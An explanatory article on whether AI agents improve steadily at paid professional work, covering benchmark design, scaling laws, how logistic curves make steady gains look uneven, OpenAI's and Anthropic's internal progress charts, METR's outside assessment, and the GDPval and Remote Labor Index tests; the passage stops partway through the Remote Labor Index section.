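# Do AI agents improve steadily at real professional work, or only on benchmarks?

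## What would steady progress at real work look like, and how is it measured?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a code editor. AI companies publish test scores with their new models, and the scores tend to rise from one model to the next. But people who might hand work to an agent want to know whether it does more of the work that someone would pay for than last year's agent did, and whether they can plan on a similar improvement next year.

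The model is the trained network. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text, but it cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the software around the model, which gives it tools, instructions and memory and passes the results of each step back to it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* separates the harness, which makes the agent run, from the scaffolding, the instructions and tools that the model works from. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, and "harness" usually covers both. An agent's score reflects both the model and the harness.

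A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method. The agent attempts each task one or more times, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) checks the result. Grading can be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected 96.12 where the answer key had 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and in a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%, so a chart of both scores would show a large gain even though the model had not changed.

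### Four kinds of evidence

General benchmarks, made up of exam questions, mathematics problems or programming puzzles, are the furthest from any job. MMLU, for instance, consists of exam-like questions in 57 academic subjects. Such tests are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and researchers can put the same questions to every model, which makes long series of scores possible. But they aren't linked to an occupation. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto 1,016 occupations, starting from the premise that nobody quite knows how scores on existing benchmarks translate into practical relevance for a job.

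A professional-task test is a benchmark whose tasks come from paid work or imitate it. *ShellBench* (2026), itself a benchmark of personal requests, lists seven sets with professional tasks, which vary widely in what they test and how they score it. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm and gives partial credit at weighted checkpoints. AutomationBench has 600 business workflows across 47 simulated apps, with misleading records planted in the data, and a program checks the apps' final state. In APEX-Agents, a language model grades 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks against a rubric. In GDPval, experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. So a score of 50% on AutomationBench would mean that half the workflows ended in the right state, but on GDPval it would mean rough parity with a professional, as judged by the experts. *Agents' Last Exam*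 (2026), which draws on more than 250 industry experts and has over 1,000 tasks, reported an average full-pass rate below 1% on its hardest tier.

These tests leave out the setting of a job. Someone has already defined the task, gathered the files and written down what counts as success, and nobody is waiting for the result.

Trials measure how much AI helps people do their work. Researchers give some people an AI tool or a stronger model, give others a weaker one or none, ideally at random, and compare how long the work takes and how good it is. Companies run similar trials, called A/B tests, by sending different versions of a product to different users. Random assignment keeps the results from being skewed by abler or keener people taking up the tool first. But trials are slow. Anthropic expects an A/B test to take days or weeks to reach statistical significance, and warns that the result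 gives little indication of why a metric changed. A trial also measures the person and the tool together, so a good result may depend a lot on the person's corrections. Each trial covers only a few models, so it provides only two or three data points for tracking progress.

Deployment outcomes are the closest measure of real work because they come from jobs that someone wanted done, such as a code change that a software team accepts or a refund that a customer receives. The stakes and complications are real, but there is no set of correct answers to check the results against, so a team may accept a change that contains a bug. There is usually no comparison group either. If users give a better model harder tasks, the success rate can stay level while the agent improves. If the company also releases a new harness in the same month, its effect can't be separated from the model's using deployment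 outcomes alone.

### Smooth, predictable, useful

People who describe progress as steady often conflate three claims, none of which implies the others. Progress is smooth if performance rises without jumps, predictable if forecasts come true, and useful if more or better work gets done.

MMLU scores are a fairly clear example of a missed forecast. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach. Their average predictions were 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.6% for a model named Chinchilla, already above the June 2023 forecast. Chinchilla was designed using one of the smoothest trends in the field, so the trend's smoothness had not helped the forecasters much.

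Showing that agents are useful takes further evidence, which no benchmark can supply by itself. *Agents' Last Exam* says that strong benchmark results have not led to "economically meaningful deployment across many professional domains", and attributes the gap largely to poor evaluation. One would expect that explanation from a paper that introduces a new benchmark, but cost, unreliability and the way firms organise work could also explain the gap. Agents can also become more useful without any change to the model, if someone builds a better harness or cuts the price.

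### The original scaling laws

Much of the expectation that progress will be smooth comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from a measured input, such as training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). It is fitted to a set of data and also holds beyond that data.

Language models learn by predicting text. At each point in a passage the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token which really came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and found that the loss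 fell along a simple curve as they added parameters, data or compute. For compute the curve has the form

L(C) = (C₀/C)^a

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant in the same units (the compute at which the formula would give a loss of exactly 1) and a is an exponent that sets how fast the loss falls. The formula assumes enough data and a sensible choice of model size for the budget. C₀ depends on how one cuts text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent matters a great deal, and Kaplan and colleagues put it at about 0.050. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. To halve the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. With logarithmic scales on both axes the points lie close to a straight line, and they did so across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Parameters and data gave similar lines,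 with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095.

The line has to bend eventually, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues built a floor into their version:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. A, B, α and β are constants that Hoffmann's group fitted to over 400 training runs. They agreed with Kaplan's group that power laws describe the loss, but disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's group would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's group would have multiplied both by a bit more than three.

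Hoffmann's group then tested the advice by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried (67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU). A scaling law is supposed to allow this: researchers fit it to small models, commit to a large one, and get a result that bears out the fit. This was only one such test, since the group had just two comparable runs at that scale. The result also means that Kaplan's lines, though straight, had led people towards models that were too big for their training data. Hoffmann's group traced the error partly to the earlier experiments' use of the same training length for all models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt on partly reconstructed data, disputes the confidence intervals for the group's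 own fit, including one that ran from 0.454 to 0.455. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

Both formulas describe errors in predicting text and have no term for work, so a law for work done would have to be established separately. Kaplan's group left open whether a lower loss would improve performance even on language tasks. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) gives the usual answer that the loss correlates with how useful a model is on average across many tasks, but usually doesn't predict when a particular skill will appear. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to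 predict than single days. In their plainest example, three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps really are. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that researchers produce them by their choice of metric. Suppose an answer has three digits and counts only if all three are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 12.5%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score 73%, so a gradual gain per digit produces a sharp gain in whole answers. Sparse data can have a similar effect, because a steep curve can look like a sudden jump when it is drawn from five models spread over many orders of magnitude. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*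 (2024) plotted more models on four tasks thought to show sudden jumps and found smooth S-curves. Its method could often predict the rise from models that scored barely above chance.

However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, improved markedly only once training loss fell below a threshold, and that the effect remained under gradual metrics. The two findings seem compatible, because a continuous curve can still bend sharply, and someone with the right data may be able to predict the bend.

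### How steady ability becomes an uneven score

Even if ability rose at a perfectly constant rate, a benchmark score would not. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C now stands for the model's capability, D for the difficulty of the benchmark and α for how steeply scores respond to the difference. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

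The same relation is easier to handle in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% success rate, and log-odds of −4 mean about one success for every 55 failures. Suppose an agent starts at −4 and gains 1 each year, which multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7.

| Year | Log-odds | Success rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
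| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |

The agent improved by the same amount in year 1 and year 4, but an observer would probably call the first year stagnation and the fourth a breakthrough. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the first year's gain is three extra successes, which could easily be luck. This is also why forecasts are hardest when scores are near zero, before the steep part of the curve begins. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

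Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year, even though the formula contains neither dates nor compute. This is decent evidence that some of the unevenness in individual benchmarks comes from their floors and ceilings. But it depends on the assumption that a single number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models, for example, scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images.

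Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks, and the mix affects how much the score rises as capability improves. Suppose half the tasks on a test have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 8, on the log-odds scale. As capability rises from 3 to 5, the score rises only from 48% to 52%, because the agent already does nearly all the easy tasks, can do almost none of the hard ones, and has no tasks in between. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, looked for such gaps in 25 popular benchmarks and found that eight had at least one spanning a tenth of the difficulty range or more. Two of the eight were small agent benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench-Mini. In the worst case, progress within such a gap can fail to show up in the score however often the test is repeated. Similarly, according to Anthropic, the code-review start-up Qodo at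 first saw little improvement in Claude Opus 4.5, because its tests consisted of one-shot coding tasks and the gains were in longer ones.

The curve flattens again near the top, which can make steady progress look like it is stalling. Three more years at the same pace would take the agent in the table to success rates of 88.1%, 95.3% and 98.2%. Failures would fall from 12 in 100 to 5 and then to 2, and that may be when the agent becomes reliable enough to do the task unsupervised. The earlier rise from 27% to 73% may have made much less difference to the person who fixes its mistakes, because they still had to check every result.

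## How do AI companies chart their models against jobs?

Few managers could say what a benchmark score of 70% means for their employees, so AI companies have begun to compare their models to workers. A company might say that one model does the work of an intern and that a later one will do the work of a researcher.

A company first chooses the human work to compare its models against. This can be a role, such as an intern or a senior engineer, or a task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses task length in the time horizon it publishes. The company then decides what counts as success, scores each model by that rule, and plots the scores by release date, sometimes with a line across the chart for human performance.

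How good a model looks depends a lot on the rule a company uses to chart it. Suppose an agent succeeds at 85% of one-hour tasks, 55% of four-hour tasks and 20% of three-day tasks. The company can call it a one-hour agent if it requires 80% success, or a four-hour agent if it requires 50%. It can also truthfully say that the agent can do tasks "including" some that take three days.

So it helps to know what each axis measures, who or what scored the results, whether the tasks or the harness changed between points, and whether the company set the milestone before seeing the results. The table covers some of these questions for the main measures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and Anthropic's 17 September post.

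| Measure | Plotted against | Scored by | Same tasks at every point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on OpenAI researchers' tasks | Month, January to July 2026 | An AI classifier | No |
| Success of coding sessions at Anthropic | Time, across six models | Claude | No |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Date | A count of lines | No |
| Speed-up of training code | Model, May 2025 to April 2026 | A timer and correctness checks | Yes |
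| Claude's next research step against a researcher's | Nine models | Claude | Yes |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that Claude "leads" | February and August 2026 | Anthropic's own models | No |

Only the two measures with fixed tasks come close to isolating improvement in the model itself, and even on those, a better harness could explain part of the gain.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI deserves some credit for setting its milestone in advance. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had the intern, which it defines as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher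 a few days.

The task length seems not to have changed between March and September. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), an article from March, also described an intern for tasks that would take a person a few days. The intern was "autonomous" in March, but by September it worked under human direction. This may only be a change of wording, since real interns work under direction too. But OpenAI's definition included no success rate and no limit on how much help the agent may get, so an agent that finished one in five three-day tasks with a researcher guiding it would arguably qualify.

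OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably need. From January to July 2026, the success rate generally rose in several groups. However, over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one human intervention.

That group only includes tasks of up to one working day, while OpenAI's definition of an intern extends to tasks of a few days. People presumably have to step in more often on those longer tasks, since OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. An intervention could be anything from a one-line hint to rescuing a failing attempt. So the success rate describes how a researcher and an agent perform together, as a trial would, but without a comparison group.

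OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is sensible, but it probably biases the sample towards work that is easy to check. For example, it is much easier to tell from a log whether a crashed run restarted than whether an experiment was worth running.

The tasks and tools also changed, as they often do in records of deployed agents. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly hand over longer, higher-level work and that their tools are evolving rapidly. Researchers may also have learned what work to keep for themselves, which would raise the success rate even if the agent had not changed.

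A higher success rate on longer tasks also doesn't mean that researchers can leave agents alone for longer. If success on 4–8 hour tasks doubled from 20% to 40%, the average would rise, but the longest task that agents complete 80% of the time wouldn't get any longer, because 40% is still below 80%. OpenAI also counts tasks on which researchers helped, so its success rate is more useful to researchers who plan to help the agent than to those who hope to leave it alone.

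OpenAI also converts its agents' running time into eight-hour "agent-workdays". By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 of these for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spent eight hours on a dead end would presumably add a full workday to the total.

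The automated researcher due in March 2028 is less clearly defined than the intern. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision and advances both deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), but doesn't say how long a task the system should be able to complete. Unless OpenAI specifies a task length and a success rate, people will probably disagree in 2028 about whether it met the target.

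### Claude as an engineer and researcher

Anthropic compares Claude's progress to a career at the company. A new employee gets a specified task, such as fixing an export button. A more experienced one gets a goal without a method, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what their team should build next quarter. Anthropic claims Claude can now handle the first two kinds of work but still has large gaps in choosing goals.

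Anthropic sorted sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, into four grades, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems. A Claude model judged whether the agent had clearly succeeded without needing corrections, a stricter rule than OpenAI's. On open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That rise, from about −1.0 to 1.2 in log-odds, would be remarkably fast on a fixed set of problems, but these came from whatever people were working on, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term.

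Anthropic's example of an "open-ended" problem is an upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crash to one debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. Nobody told Claude how to find the fault, but it was clear what a solution would look like. Even a 100% success rate on such problems would not show whether Claude could decide what to build next quarter.

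Anthropic also counts the lines of code Claude writes. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The count seems fairly conservative, because it covers only code merged for production, and some of the lines Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude came from automatic generators rather than people.

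But Claude's share of the lines of code doesn't measure its share of the job. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged in 2024. Some of that remainder is generated code, or Claude's work that the count missed. Even so, Claude's share can rise because agents add code without replacing any that people write. Some of the added work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a human four years. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

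The speed-up test is a much cleaner comparison. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would take four to eight hours to reach 4x.

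On a chart of speedup multiples, Mythos Preview appears far above Opus 4, but a chart of running times would look very different. A training run that originally took an hour would take 20 minutes after Opus 4's changes, 15 after the human's, and a little over one after Mythos Preview's. Opus 4 had therefore already saved 40 of the 60 minutes, although the later savings were surely harder to find.

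Anthropic advises against anchoring on the multiple, which depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and against reading it as a speed-up of real training. It considers the comparisons between models and with the human more informative. That seems right, although the human figure covers a day's work at most and gives little idea of how far a researcher would get in a week. The test is also a single task for which someone else set the goal and the scoring, and Anthropic acknowledges that such work is only one part of research.

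To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had started on a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged the model's suggestion against the human's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way, so the gain is only suggestive. Anthropic had also picked moments where the human's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the human's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

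In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents work on a whole research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, but they used 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute, while two people working normal hours for a week put in around 80 hours. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

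### The R&D Automation Index

In its September post, Anthropic tried to measure all of this work with a single number. It borrowed a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. The paper lists over sixty tasks that make up AI research and development and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. At level 0, people don't use AI for the task. At level 1, they occasionally use it for convenience, such as to look things up. At level 2, AI "assists" by speeding up parts of the task while a human stays in charge. At level 3, it "collaborates" by doing large chunks under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and corrects it. At level 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

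Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

The size of the jump from under 1% to 26% depends on where the line between levels 3 and 4 falls, and it exaggerates how far the typical task moved. Suppose the degree of automation varies across tasks along a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. If 1% of the work was at level 4 or above in February, the average task was at about level 2.8. If 26% was at level 4 or above in August, the average had risen to about 3.7, and 91% of the work would be at level 3 or above, which fits the figure Anthropic reported. On these assumptions, the typical task moved up by a bit less than one level, which is still a lot for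 six months.

The ratings depend on judgment, and Epoch AI calls its own use of the scale "quite subjective". Anthropic had its own models apply the scale to Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If the models overrated Claude's role by the same amount in February and August, the trend would still hold. But the records may also have changed, for example if staff wrote more about Claude's part in their work as they used it more.

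Epoch AI published its scale in June, so Anthropic presumably rated the February work after the fact, with no target that it could have missed. The percentage also depends on how finely Anthropic divides the work. If it split one coding task that Claude leads into five and counted each equally, Claude's share would rise with no change in who does what. The share also rises if Claude leads work that nobody would otherwise have done, even though people are leading as much as before.

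### What an outside group found

The companies can fairly reply that nobody else could draw these charts, because only OpenAI and Anthropic hold the records of what their staff asked for and what the agents did. Outside researchers have to rely mostly on benchmarks, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect real-world automation. Both companies also publish reasons for doubting their own numbers. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its measures of agent use would suggest, and argues that the law should require companies to track this kind of progress in public. Anthropic plans to keep publishing its measurements and to bring in outside evaluators, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*.

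METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and looked at some of the company's records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Extending the earlier trend in October 2025 would therefore have predicted about half the progress that followed. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

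METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rather than from a chart of jobs. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the speed-up since October 2025 at a factor of 1.9, with METR's 95% confidence interval running from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR adds that the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

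The trend also depends on which models are included. Companies usually plot models by release date, which leaves out unreleased models they use internally. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the results for public models alone could be explained by a single jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. When METR added newer unreleased models, that explanation no longer fit the data, and the estimate rose to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given for an earlier set of models.

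Anthropic's staff report a far larger effect on their own work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put the figure at around twelve times on average. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

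Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

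## Do scores rise steadily on tests built from professional work?

Professional-task tests give every model the same tasks, which avoids one weakness of the companies' internal records. They should therefore be a good place to look for steady improvement at paid work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of these tests for Epoch AI, and most of the table comes from that review.

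| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them | Finished freelance projects | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | Human evaluators | An AI model with a rubric |
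| Success | As good as the professional's work, or better | As good as the professional's work, or better | Every item on the rubric met |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

### GDPval

OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and picked the mainly digital occupations in each with the highest total earnings. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, order clerks and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work. OpenAI published five per occupation, and its reported scores come from those 220 tasks.

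The agent receives a written request, usually with reference files, and produces a finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck without asking any questions. One task is to quote a price to a buyer of medical equipment. An expert in the same occupation then compares the result with a professional's work without knowing which is which. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected nine such comparisons per task for each model. They admit that the blinding was imperfect, since models have recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time.

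The best model in September 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that frontier models were improving "roughly linearly" over time, but they based this only on OpenAI's own models. Not counting ties, GPT-4o (May 2024) won 12.5% of its comparisons, o4-mini and o3 (both April 2025) won 29.1% and 35.2%, and GPT-5 (August 2025) won 39.0%.

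A straight line from GPT-4o's score to GPT-5's passes through about 32% in April 2025, between the scores of the two models released that month, so "roughly linear" is a fair description. But four models with three release dates are too few to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. The size of the gain also depends on how it is counted. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the gain as "more than doubled" in the text and "more than tripled" in a caption. Wins alone tripled, so the lower figure probably includes ties.

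The line did reasonably well as a forecast. It would have predicted a win rate of about 46% for December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Brand and Burnham report 50% for that model and 60% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses more computation on each task. With ties included, the two models are much closer, at 71% and 74%.

These human-graded results are separate from GDPval-AA, which the company Artificial Analysis runs on the public tasks. At the time of Brand and Burnham's review, an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the work of two models at a time, with no human work included. The comparisons produce Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Rising ratings on GDPval-AA show that newer models beat older ones, but they don't measure how the models compare with professionals.

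Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tests and training data, has also run models on 213 of the public tasks and on 132 new ones it wrote in the same style. Its results for three Claude models, from its earlier leaderboard and its *APEX Benchmarks*, show how much the choice of tasks can matter.

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
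| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% |

Between May and September 2026, scores barely rose on the public tasks but rose 17 points on the new ones. Part of the difference comes from the ceiling at 100%. But even in log-odds, the gain on the new tasks was more than twice as large (0.78 against 0.33), assuming Mercor kept both sets unchanged over the summer. The new tasks may separate strong models better, or the models may have seen the public ones in training. Either way, the public tasks are no longer a good measure of the pace of progress. Mercor's scores also can't be used to extend OpenAI's series, because they come from separate runs.

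Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what a higher win rate might be worth to someone who uses the model. Suppose an expert gives the model a task, reviews the result, and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time for the review, H is the time the expert would need alone, and w is the model's win rate. On the public tasks R averaged 109 minutes and H averaged 404. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so with a win rate of 39% the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes. The expert works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o the same expert would have needed about 464 minutes, and would have been better off without it.

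The break-even point is a win rate of about 28%, so a steady rise in the score could have produced no benefit for a year and then a small one. Even a model that won every time would make the expert only about three and a half times as fast, unless the review got shorter. The formula probably understates the benefit by treating every loss as worthless. When other experts reviewed work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. But the formula also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, and the experts judged that about 3% of the losing work would have been catastrophic if anyone had used it.

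### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI collected old projects that clients had already paid 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they started with 550 projects and kept 240, with a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. They excluded physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge. Evaluators also have to be able to see or hear the result, so the selection favours 3D models, architecture, video and design.

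The agent gets the client's brief and files. One client, for example, wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic images in two colours of gold. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, so a cheap logo counts as much as an expensive building design.

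Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

The table shows the best agent at launch and six later Claude models. Each published rate corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

| Agent | Date | Projects passed | Automation rate | Log-odds |
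|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 4.17% | −3.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 20 | 8.33% | −2.40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 38 | 15.8% | −1.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 43 | 17.9% | −1.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 51 | 21.3% | −1.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By 10 November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% | −0.35 |

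Fable 5's score was originally 16.1%, or −1.65 in log-odds. That figure covered only 218 of the projects, as The Decoder reported.

From Manus to Fable 5, the log-odds rise by 0.53, 0.74 and 0.73, so the four agents would lie close to a straight line on a chart that spaced them equally. But their releases were not equally spaced. Epoch AI dates Opus 4.6 to 5 February and Fable 5 to 9 June, and Anthropic released Opus 4.8 12 days before Fable 5. The log-odds therefore rose about as much in those 12 days as in the 16 weeks before them.

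It seems more sensible to treat Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as a cheaper and a more expensive model from the same period than as successive steps, since Anthropic presumably didn't make four months of progress in 12 days. Fable 5 costs more per token than Opus 4.8, and the testers allowed it $150 per project instead of $50.

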